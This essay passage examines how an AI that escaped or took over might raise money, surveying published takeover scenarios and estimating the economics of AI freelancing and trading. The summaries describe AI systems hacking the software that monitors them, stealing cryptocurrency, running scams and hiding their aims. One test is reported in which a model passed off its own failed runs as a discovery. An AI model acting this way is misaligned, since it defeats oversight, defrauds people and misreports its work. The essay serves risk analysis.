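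Impett added that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about our world from Wikipedia and Twitter rather than by touching it. This is now a weak objection to the crowdwork, because by 2025 GPT-5 could handle software jobs that take a person an hour, which are much harder than labelling images.

The complaint about capitalism applies more directly to how the Omegas make their money. They can double it every eight hours because they alone sell cheap machine labour in a market priced for humans. Tegmark concedes this in chapter 4. If other companies had software that could do MTurk tasks, he writes, competition would push the price of those tasks down to almost nothing, and nobody would make windfall profits. He thinks the same is true of every other way the Omegas get rich quickly. In his view, they succeed because Prometheus improves within days, before anyone can copy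 it, whereas rivals could have caught up if AI had improved slowly over decades.

AI has improved quickly since 2017, but several companies have sold similar systems, and some MTurk workers were among the buyers. Researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). AI was therefore doing paid crowdwork under human names, much as in the story, except that real people owned the accounts and kept the wages.

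Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on July 30, 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported, and shut down the marketplace on September 30. It cited only an internal assessment. Krista Pawloski, who worked on MTurk and organises its workers through the advocacy group Turkopticon, said the marketplace had been declining for years because Amazon invested little in it and workers left for rival platforms. AI may have hastened the closure, but Amazon has not said so.

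Companies still pay people to label data and train models, and The Next Web reports that this market has grown. Much of the work now goes through firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. The newer firms sell access to selected workers and expert judgement, while MTurk offered work on tasks for a few cents each.

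## Earned and stolen money in other takeover accounts

Tegmark builds a story around how an AI makes its first money, while most other well-known takeover accounts cover this in a sentence or two. In several of them, the AI never needs its own money because companies put it in charge of theirs.

### Money as one option among several

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early account in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with a high IQ rather than of what separates humans from mice. They then conclude that "intelligence is no match for money". He objects that mice don't use money, and that business sense and charm also come from the brain. Humans beat lions by inventing weapons rather than growing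 better claws, and he expects a much more intelligent AI to find its own route to power in the same way.

The chapter's best-known example involves a small expense. An AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive, and the resulting proteins become the first stage of a nanotechnology that the AI controls. The laboratories would presumably charge for the DNA, but the example has no step for raising the money. Almost any source would do for a sum that small, and the AI would not need to pay a helper it had fooled.

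Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, hacking lets the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure, while economic productivity lets it make money to spend on the takeover. The other four are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people and researching technology.

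Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with economic productivity at that level would be better at making money than all of humanity, so his argument is of little help in judging whether a copy with ordinary professional skills could earn enough to cover its costs.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself and then prepares in secret. While preparing, it may do business, lawful or not, to buy computing power and data. To act in the physical world, it can hack robots and automated laboratories, talk people into helping, or pay for services with money it has made online. Bostrom allows for both earning and stealing, and his argument doesn't depend on which the AI does. The AI could also do without money, since hacking and persuasion would get it the same things.

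### Theft as the first step

Carl Shulman, whose "dry tinder" phrase Karnofsky borrowed, discussed several takeover routes with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman reasons that a newly powerful AI has enormous mental resources but hardly any physical ones, so its early moves will need knowledge more than equipment, as cyberattacks do. North Korea already steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and Shulman suggests that an AI could do the same and hire people with the proceeds. His reasoning would equally favour selling software or advice, which needs as little equipment, but his example is theft.

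Patel objected that somebody has to open a bank account in person and that the financial system is full of delays and regulations. Shulman called the theft "a fairly minor, simple example" and didn't explain how the AI would get around these obstacles. He said that tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't build a national army but would pay for less conspicuous things, such as hiring people online, including criminals, who don't know who they are working for.

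The AI gets most of its resources in other ways. In one version, it hacks the servers it runs on and the software meant to monitor it, then carries on as if nothing had happened. People believe the AI is safe, so they keep supplying it with computing power and build factories and robots for it to operate. Rival countries racing each other may also build automated armies. The takeover happens when the army disobeys an order.

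In another version, the AI offers advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, such as North Korea, in exchange for server farms, robots and workers. Shulman thinks the knowledge an AI embodies might be worth as much as the planet. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept, though he could imagine the AI posing as the Yakuza, a customer that Amazon's cloud business had turned away. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would accept if it refused.

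If the technology works as promised, this is honest earning by the minimal definition, on a far larger scale than crowdwork. It looks much less honest under the stricter questions, because the AI is selling its developer's model and has strong reasons to lie about its plans.

In Shulman's account, an AI needs stolen money only if it starts its takeover early. An AI that can wait gets its factories and robots from people who think they are building them for their own use. It might not be able to wait if it expects a newer model to replace it, or if people are likely to discover what it has done.

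Theft also comes first in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Three chapters follow Sable, an AI made by a company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, copies of Sable running on customers' networks begin to coordinate and steal the eight-terabyte file that contains the model. To run it, Sable gets the use of 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting capacity from existing server farms. Galvanic had used 100 times as many for one overnight test.

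Sable does earn money later. Over two months, copies of a smaller public version, which Sable has secretly replaced with its own design, run scams and take remote freelance jobs, using generated video to pass as human in interviews. This is the same deception as Marta Reis's, with video added. By then Sable already has its own hardware, so the fees are extra income rather than starting capital. Its expenses include bribing researchers, funding foreign laboratories and getting robots delivered to a remote barn through a human intermediary.

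Yudkowsky and Soares could have left out Sable's thefts, scams and freelancing. In "Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?", on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that they chose a slow and comprehensible version of events. The story could have jumped from the start of its first chapter to its third, where Sable becomes superintelligent. They mean only the ending as a prediction, so showing that Sable could not have raised the money would not weaken their main claim.

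It would still matter to readers who find the slow version more realistic. In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that people could stop a real AI at each obstacle Sable gets past. Intelligence agencies in the story blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, but Kraus finds it implausible that people living with AI that capable would never suspect an AI. If they did, Sable would have a harder time keeping stolen money and machines.

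### Companies that hand over the money

Stories about an AI stealing or earning money usually begin with its escape. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) complains that most discussion assumes one sequence, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He thinks this could happen but that concentrating on it hides other routes.

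One of those routes is ordinary business. Sotala's earlier post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes AI systems making up a growing share of the economy, which gives people more reason to develop them and to hand over control to them. An AI that gradually gained power this way might later find a means of becoming much more powerful all at once.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives a fuller version. In its first half, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Firms aim for profit, and over time they make more of it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies but control very little, because when they try to use the money, their advisers manipulate them into believing that it has had an effect.

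In the second half of Christiano's account, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first, because being useful is the easiest way to get it. They might provide services that make money for themselves and their owners, and give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. Later, once these systems are established, an automated company might simply steal the money. Sable does this in the opposite order, stealing first and freelancing afterwards.

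The AI researcher Andrew Critch also left out theft. In his 2021 post on the "production web", companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their jobs. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest. They begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until together they can operate without outside suppliers. The remaining human employees leave with generous retirement packages.

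Each company tries to maximise production in its own industry, and none plans to overthrow anyone. By the time people realise that the companies are working against human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep using up land, water and air that people need and machines don't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond companies. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without human workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that taxes AI companies instead of citizens can ignore the citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do. No AI has to seek power in this account, so it is a borderline case of "takeover" as the word is normally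 used.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has an ending in which the race between the United States and China continues and the AI conspires against its makers from inside the leading company. It designs its own successor, advises the government and runs a growing share of the economy. Both countries set up special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual bureaucracy. The scenario also discusses the possibility that the AI could escape at an earlier stage, when it would hack into servers to run its copies, but doesn't describe it taking paid work.

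An invented case shows how this could happen without a crime. Suppose the furniture maker who hired Marta Reis lets an AI system choose its timber suppliers. The system saves money, so the owner lets it set prices and, later, sign contracts for up to $10,000. After five years it makes nearly all of the firm's purchases, and the owner approves quarterly summaries that it writes. The money still legally belongs to the owner, but starting capital is a matter of control, and in that sense the AI has acquired the company's budget.

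The obvious objection is that the owner can switch the system off. Critch answers that a firm that puts slower humans back in charge loses business to competitors that don't. Christiano answers that the owner may see no reason to switch it off, because the summaries look fine. Neither answer shows that owners would fail to keep control. Both would be much weaker if companies could cheaply check what their AI systems were doing, or if the systems reliably told them.

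### How the accounts compare

| Account | Where the resources come from | What they pay for | Does the argument need this money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Not stated | DNA, perhaps a helper | Barely |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Business or theft | Computing, data, services | No |
| Christiano, 2019 | Useful work for owners | Wider influence | Partly, since advice brings influence too |
| Critch, 2021 | Sales by automated firms | Materials, factories | Yes |
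| Shulman, 2023 | Theft, trade with states, unsuspecting humans | Hired people, servers, robots | Not the stolen part |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Theft, then scams and freelancing | Chips, bribes, laboratories | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary business and taxes | Whatever firms and states buy | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The developer and governments | Data centres, robots | Yes, but the AI needs none of its own |

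When the AI acts from outside human institutions, its money is nearly always replaceable, because it has enough other abilities to get the same resources by hacking or persuasion. Income matters much more when the AI stays inside, because profit is the reason people hand over control. That income is mostly honest in the minimal sense, at least at first, and it belongs to someone other than the AI.

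These accounts don't shift cleanly from earning to theft over time. Bostrom allowed for both in 2014, and Karnofsky's escaped system in 2022 steals its first servers and then earns money. Shulman and the Sable story, which came later, both start with stealing. But two accounts are weak evidence of a trend, and Yudkowsky and Soares list theft alongside several alternatives.

The evidence is better for a shift towards accounts in which AI is put in charge. Four of the eight accounts in the table, all from 2019 or later, rely mainly on this route, and it is also one of Shulman's. It already appears in Sotala's 2016 post, so its later popularity probably has more to do with how companies came to use AI than with the idea being new. Earlier writers had to explain how a system in a sealed laboratory would reach the outside world. When Patel asked in 2023 about an AI breaking out of an isolated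 computer, Shulman pointed out that AI systems were already connected to the internet.

AIs therefore earn money for themselves less often in this literature than the fame of Tegmark's story suggests. Such earnings matter most in Karnofsky's second world, because the escaped system there has no superpowers to use instead.

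## What a working copy earns, what it costs, and how fast the profit can grow

Karnofsky's escaped AI starts on a few hacked servers and has to rent the rest, so it can grow only while its copies bring in more than they cost to run. Qu and colleagues write this as a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

On the left is the revenue an agent can expect over some period, such as a day or a week. On the right is the full cost of running it over the same period. Marta Reis's $90 translation can show what each cost covers, with invented amounts:

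- C_inf is inference, the model's own computation: $3 to read the manual and write the Portuguese.
- C_tool is outside software and services: $1 for a database of furniture terms.
- C_cloud is rented servers and storage: $1 for the time the job takes.
- C_tx is transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency fees in mind, but a freelance site's commission belongs here too: $8.
- C_retry is the waste from failed attempts: $1 for a draft that the copy threw away.

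The job costs $14. If nine clients in ten accept and pay for the translation, the copy can expect $81 a job and passes the test easily. When a client rejects the work, the copy loses the fee and has already paid for the computation.

The formula has no term for finding customers. Hara and colleagues found that MTurk workers spent much of their time unpaid, partly because they were looking for tasks. Waiting costs an AI copy less than it costs a person, because the copy uses hardly any computation when it isn't generating text. But it still has to write proposals, and the computation for those costs money even when nobody answers.

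Estimates of the running cost vary widely. Qu and colleagues mention that one model, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour in some configurations, while agent software such as OpenClaw can use so many tokens that it becomes expensive. Li and Bye's projections imply much higher prices for the best models. A fifth of their projected agents, about 7 to 34 million, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, so customers would pay between $9 and $92 for each hour an agent runs. An AI with its own copy of the model would avoid the developer's markup and pay only for hardware.

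### Tests on real freelance jobs

Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. The nearest thing is the *Remote Labor Index*, for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects worth $143,991 in all. They got most of the projects by hiring freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and buying samples of their past jobs. Each project includes the client's brief, the freelancer's starting files and the finished product. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company.

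These are much bigger jobs than MTurk tasks. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest project cost over $10,000.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

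Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that when those early agents failed, their work was amateurish in 45.6% of cases and incomplete in 35.7%. Some videos stopped partway through, some files were corrupt or empty, and some designs showed a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Most of the successes were in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

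The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 test scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The agents also had better testing conditions than before, with up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a larger budget. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better setup, but an AI working for itself could use the same methods.

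Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when US restrictions on Fable 5 took effect. A rate of 16.1% on those 218 means 35 successes. If the other 22 had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% figure fits 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that three of the 22 succeeded.

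The July ranking came out before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher. The index also leaves out some work that AI does well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. But it also leaves out customer service, tutoring and other work that involves dealing with the client, which freelancers have to do to get paid. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham argued in a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, listed on Longterm Wiki, that the tasks in benchmarks of this kind are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole job.

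Epoch AI has tested newer models on the work of its own staff, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. They warn that this is still a failing grade, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. On one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models.

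Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

Programmers have been more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This may not contradict Epoch AI's results, since Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks requiring judgment. A copy that has to cover its own costs can specialise in the work it does well.

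### A rough profit and loss account

The index can give a first estimate of whether a copy would break even. Dividing $143,991 by 240 gives about $600 a project. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which charges more per token. If a copy attempted every project, collected the professional's fee whenever its work was good enough and always spent up to the cap, the results would be:

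| Model | Automation rate | Expected income per project | Spending cap | Income per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | $0.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | $0.63 |

Opus 4.8 exactly breaks even. Fable 5 completes nearly twice as many projects but loses $55 on each attempt.

The actual costs were lower than this, because the Center for AI Safety chose caps that few projects would reach. Fable 5 makes a profit if it spends less than $95 on average. But the caps seem to cover mainly the price of tokens, so the rented desktop, the graphics chip and the freelance site's commission might be extra.

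The $600 average is also misleading because a few large projects pull it up. If the AI succeeded only on jobs that paid the median of $200, Fable 5 could expect $32 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $17. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and longer projects usually pay more. Mazeika and colleagues define a more direct measure, "dollars earned", which adds up the fees for successful projects. The July announcement, however, concentrates on automation rates.

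Dissatisfied clients are a bigger problem. Fable 5 would disappoint about five out of six clients, and Opus 4.8 eleven out of twelve. A freelancer with that record would get little repeat business, and a client who had paid in advance for a bad advertisement would want a refund.

The copy could avoid this by sending only its good work, if it could tell which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.25% and 8.3%. Even if this judge never rejected good work, clients would therefore refuse at least 55% of what it approved, which is still far better than the eleven out of twelve they would refuse without screening.

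Choosing jobs carefully would help more. A copy would do better to skip engagement rings and floor plans and stick to the audio clips and reports that AI can already produce reliably. In the translation example, each dollar of cost brings in nearly $6. That figure is invented, but a large margin is plausible wherever clients nearly always accept the work, since running GPT-5 on an hour-long software job costs $1 to $10. The average across the index is a better measure of how much of the freelance market AI can serve than of whether a copy could cover its costs in some part of it.

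A copy with little money can also go broke even if its projects would break even on average, because it will lose its server the first time it can't pay the rent. With an 8.3% success rate and a cost of $50 a project, $600 buys 12 attempts, and there is a 35% chance that all of them fail. To have a 95% chance of at least one payment, the copy needs 35 attempts, or $1,750.

Falling costs could change these results within months. If the price of a given level of performance keeps dropping 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman found, Fable 5's $150 would fall to $95 in about nine weeks. After a year, $50 worth of Opus 4.8's work would cost less than $4. But part of this drop comes from newer, more efficient models doing the same work, and an AI that runs only copies of itself would miss that part. It could rent the newer models as tools, much as Prometheus writes simple programs to do its crowdwork,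 and keep its own copies for planning. Even then, everyone else's costs would fall at the same time, including its clients'.

### How payment delays and margins set the pace

Suppose a copy spends all its money on running costs, collects its income and then spends all of that on running more copies. If each dollar of cost brings in m dollars, then after n rounds the original stake has become:

money after n rounds = starting money × m^n

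Each round lasts from when the AI pays for computing until it can spend the client's payment. In Tegmark's story, m is 2 and a round lasts eight hours. The table shows how long it takes to turn $1,000 into $1 million under other assumptions, if there is always enough work.

| Income per dollar spent | Paid after 8 hours | Paid after 1 week | Paid after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 24 days | 1.4 years | 6 years |
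| $1.50 | 6 days | 4 months | 1.4 years |
| $2 | 3 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| $10 | 1 day | 3 weeks | 3 months |

If clients take three times as long to pay, the profit takes three times as long to grow by the same factor. Changes in the margin matter most when it is thin. Raising income from $1.10 to $1.50 per dollar spent makes growth more than four times as fast, while raising it from $2 to $10 makes growth only about three times as fast.

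The same formula gives the time Karnofsky's escaped AI would need to grow from three copies to 300 million. If each dollar spent brings in $2, this takes nine days when clients pay after eight hours, six months when they pay after a week, and a little over two years when they pay after 30 days. If each dollar brings in $1.10 and clients pay after 30 days, it takes 16 years, and by then many generations of newer models would have replaced this one.

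All these figures hold only if the copy can always find enough work. A copy that started with $14, translated manuals on the terms above and waited two weeks for each payment would have about $525,000 after twelve weeks. To reinvest it all, the copy would need 37,500 translation jobs in the next two weeks, but it would have run out of furniture makers who need translations long before then.

### Running out of customers

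The market is saturated when additional copies earn little because no work is left at the old price. How many copies that takes depends on how broadly the market is defined. Upwork (2025) gives a forecast of $1.3 trillion a year by 2028 for "contingent digital knowledge work", meaning computer-based work by people who are not permanent staff. The forecast comes from a study that Upwork commissioned, and Upwork has an interest in a high figure.

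A single platform is far smaller. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million projects on Upwork in 2025, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. If every project led to a job at the Remote Labor Index's average price, clients would spend about $1.3 billion a year on them, a thousandth of the larger figure, or about $3.6 million a day. This estimate could be too high because many postings probably lead to no job, or too low because some contracts run for months.

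At Fable 5's automation rate, an AI could do about $570,000 worth of those jobs each day. Suppose it wins one in ten of them, spends half of the income on running costs and is paid after a week. Starting with $1,000, it would double its money every week for about eight weeks, until it was doing all the jobs it could win. After that, its profit would stay at about $28,500 a day, or $10 million a year.

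An income of $28,500 a day would be far more than an AI needs to keep running on a few servers, but very little for one that wants hundreds of millions of copies. At $1 an hour, it pays for fewer than 1,200 copies running around the clock. Running 300 million copies at that price would cost $2.6 trillion a year, twice Upwork's forecast for the entire market. Costs could fall a further 13-fold, which would bring the bill down to about $200 billion, but the copies would still need to capture about 15% of the whole market to cover it.

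Pay would also fall before the work ran out. Imagine that clients buy 1,000 translations a day at $90 and that they buy twice as many whenever the price halves. They then spend $90,000 a day whatever the price. If each translation costs $6 to produce, leaving commission aside:

- At 1,000 translations a day, the price is $90 and the copies make $84,000.
- At 4,000, the price is $22.50 and they make $66,000.
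- At 15,000, the price is $6 and they make nothing.

An AI that controlled all the copies would notice this and hold some back, as the Omega Team did when it limited its income from MTurk. But it can't keep prices up if other people are selling the same labour. The furniture maker doesn't need Marta Reis if a chatbot will translate the manual for a few dollars. Copies of one model also have the same strengths, so they compete for the same jobs, while a human workforce of that size would spread out over thousands of trades because people differ in what they can do.

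The result depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If halving the price brought in four times as many orders, total spending would double and adding copies would stay profitable for longer. Translation might well work like this, because there are many manuals that nobody would pay $90 to translate.

### What has happened on Upwork

Upwork data show how these forces work in a market where people both compete with AI and use it. The evidence is indirect because few, if any, of the sellers are AI systems working for themselves.

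Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Siddiq and Zhang also measured how well freelancers' education, job history, ratings from past clients and descriptions of their skills predicted who got hired. In the exposed categories, these together became about 7.8% less useful as predictors. The hourly rate became more useful, and work moved towards cheaper freelancers.

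A working copy has no degree and no job history unless it invents them, so it does better in a market where clients care less about either. It can also undercut almost anyone, but so can every other copy, and profit margins get thin when clients choose by price.

Other counts show much larger falls than 7%. Vollna found that postings fell in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32%, IT and networking down 27% and translation down 20%. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Upwork's management told investors that AI was hitting contracts of $500 or less. A new copy with no reputation would start with jobs of this size, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index pays $200. The posting counts and the 7% figure measure different things, since a posting is only a request for work,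 and a general fall in postings could have causes other than AI.

Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total income rose by about 65%. The fall in income per contract was far too small to suggest that the market was saturated. Lower prices don't explain all of the growth in contracts, though, because interest in AI was growing anyway.

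OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report written with Upwork, emphasises the larger budgets of AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price AI projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month, but that advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. Clients seem to be ordering bigger projects at much the same rate of pay. Such projects would still suit an AI copy if the client pays for the result, because the copy can work through the extra hours quickly and cheaply. These comparisons don't show that the AI label caused the larger budgets, and OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if AI appears to create freelance work.

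### Moving to other work

A defender of Karnofsky's argument can reply that translators are a bad model for his copies. Each copy can do any remote job, so when translation stops paying, it can switch to bookkeeping or web design the same day. People need months or years to change trades, yet some have done so. According to Knowledge at Wharton, freelancers in threatened fields such as copywriting were far more likely than others to move into new categories after ChatGPT appeared, although established freelancers across the platform also submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids.

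Working copies can move to other kinds of work. *Payrolls to Prompts (2026)* summarises earlier research that found demand fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for skills that complement AI, such as machine-learning programming and chatbot development, held steady or rose. Cheap labour also creates jobs that nobody would have commissioned before, so adding up today's spending understates what a large AI workforce could earn.

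The reply works well against the claim that copies would exhaust MTurk or Upwork and then stop, but less well as a defence of fast profits. Today's copies can't do every remote job. Pay tends to hold up in the work that AI still does badly, where a copy would have to throw away most of what it produced. When a new model can do such work well, everyone who rents that model can offer it from the same day. Large margins last only until other sellers notice the opportunity, which might allow several rounds of growth but probably not 27 doublings.

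The supply of chips also limits growth. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could hold up the use of even the chips that manufacturers ship. An AI that wants to double its copies every week needs twice as many chips each week. When chips are scarce, it has to outbid companies that run similar models on them. Those companies can afford to pay nearly as much as the work brings in, so most of the profit goes to whoever owns the chips.

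If chips became plentiful, they would be cheaper to rent, but many more copies would be looking for work, so their pay would fall too. An AI with ordinary skills therefore has trouble keeping a large profit margin whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

An AI would do much better if it could do something that no AI for rent could do, as Prometheus and the escaped system in Karnofsky's second world could. An AI that escaped from a developer with a lead of several months might also have this advantage during those months. With $2 of income per dollar spent and weekly payment, six months is enough for 26 doublings, so a shortage of customers and chips would limit its growth well before a shortage of time did.

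## Trading and running businesses as sources of income

A copy that does freelance work has to find clients, satisfy them and then wait for its money. An AI that trades on a financial market can skip all of this. It buys what it expects to rise in price or bets against what it expects to fall, and nobody asks to see its past work. Cryptocurrency trades settle within minutes, and American share trades settle on the next working day. Currency markets handle trillions of dollars a day, compared with perhaps $3.6 million on Upwork.

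Karnofsky suggests quantitative finance as a way for his escaped AI to make money, but the hard part is getting any margin at all. The idea is appealing because even a small margin would compound quickly if each round lasted minutes and customers never ran out.

### Where trading profits come from

A trader beats the market by knowing something the price doesn't yet reflect, or by working it out sooner than others. Suppose an AI reads a company's accounts and correctly concludes that its profits will rise. If other traders have drawn the same conclusion, the shares already cost more and the AI gains nothing by being right. It still pays a fee on every trade, so without an advantage it will slowly fall behind somebody who just holds the shares.

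An AI with an advantage needs capital to use it. A copy that makes 10% in a month on $1,000 has earned $100, about as much as Marta Reis gets for one manual. Even if the copy gained 1% every day, which would be an astonishing record, it would take about 23 months to turn $1,000 into $1 million.

Bigger sums bring a different problem, because buying pushes the price up. Say a share costs $10, the AI knows that it will soon be worth $10.20, and every 1,000 shares it buys raise the price by a cent:

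- If it buys 1,000 shares, it pays $10.005 on average and makes $195.
- If it buys 20,000, it pays $10.10 on average and makes $2,000.
- If it buys 40,000, it pays $10.20 on average and makes nothing.

The AI can't get more than $2,000 out of this piece of knowledge, however much money it has.

Trading firms use AI too, and they can rent the same models. They also have private data and faster connections to the exchanges, which an escaped AI would lack. Copies of one model would also compete with each other, as they do for freelance jobs. An AI that understood markets far better than anyone else could still make a fortune, but Karnofsky's escaped AI is only about as able as a skilled person, and skilled people already compete in these markets.

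### Contests between AI traders

The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a general-purpose language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks, until November 3, 2025.

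Four of the six AI models in the tournament lost money, each having started with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek, followed by Claude, Gemini and Grok, with GPT-5 last on $4,126. Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the last-placed model's loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's figure implies. Holding either cash or bitcoin would have beaten the four losing models, since bitcoin's price ended the contest close to where it had started.

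According to Aigazine, a newer version of Grok won the next round, which ended on December 3, with a gain of 12% in two weeks. Shortly afterwards, Qwen3 Max, which had won the previous round, had $5,953 left of a new $10,000 stake, and DeepSeek had $5,940.

Luck could easily produce results like these. If six traders had no skill and their accounts typically moved by 5% a day, each would typically gain or lose about 19% over 14 days. If they traded independently, there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one finished 19% or more ahead. Qwen's 22% gain is therefore weak evidence of trading skill. A real advantage of 0.1% a day would take about 10,000 days of results to distinguish from luck by the usual statistical standard.

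Short contests are better at exposing bad habits. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* attributes Qwen's success to avoiding excessive trading. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, conceded that language models handle long series of numbers poorly and that the contest had given them only such series. He planned to make the next round more statistically rigorous.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a live test of currency trading in which returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. Models that traded more or took greater risks did not necessarily earn more, and the models that were best at reasoning and programming were not necessarily the best traders. These results are some evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable AI can raise its first money on the markets.

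Researchers can also replay recorded prices, which is quicker. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) did this with four prediction markets, where people bet on events such as football games and the weather in New York. A small, cheap OpenAI model lost 2.77%, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model lost slightly less per contract but did worse overall, mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts. A simple old rule, which bets that prices will return to their recent average, gained 1.67%, nearly all of it from a single bitcoin market.

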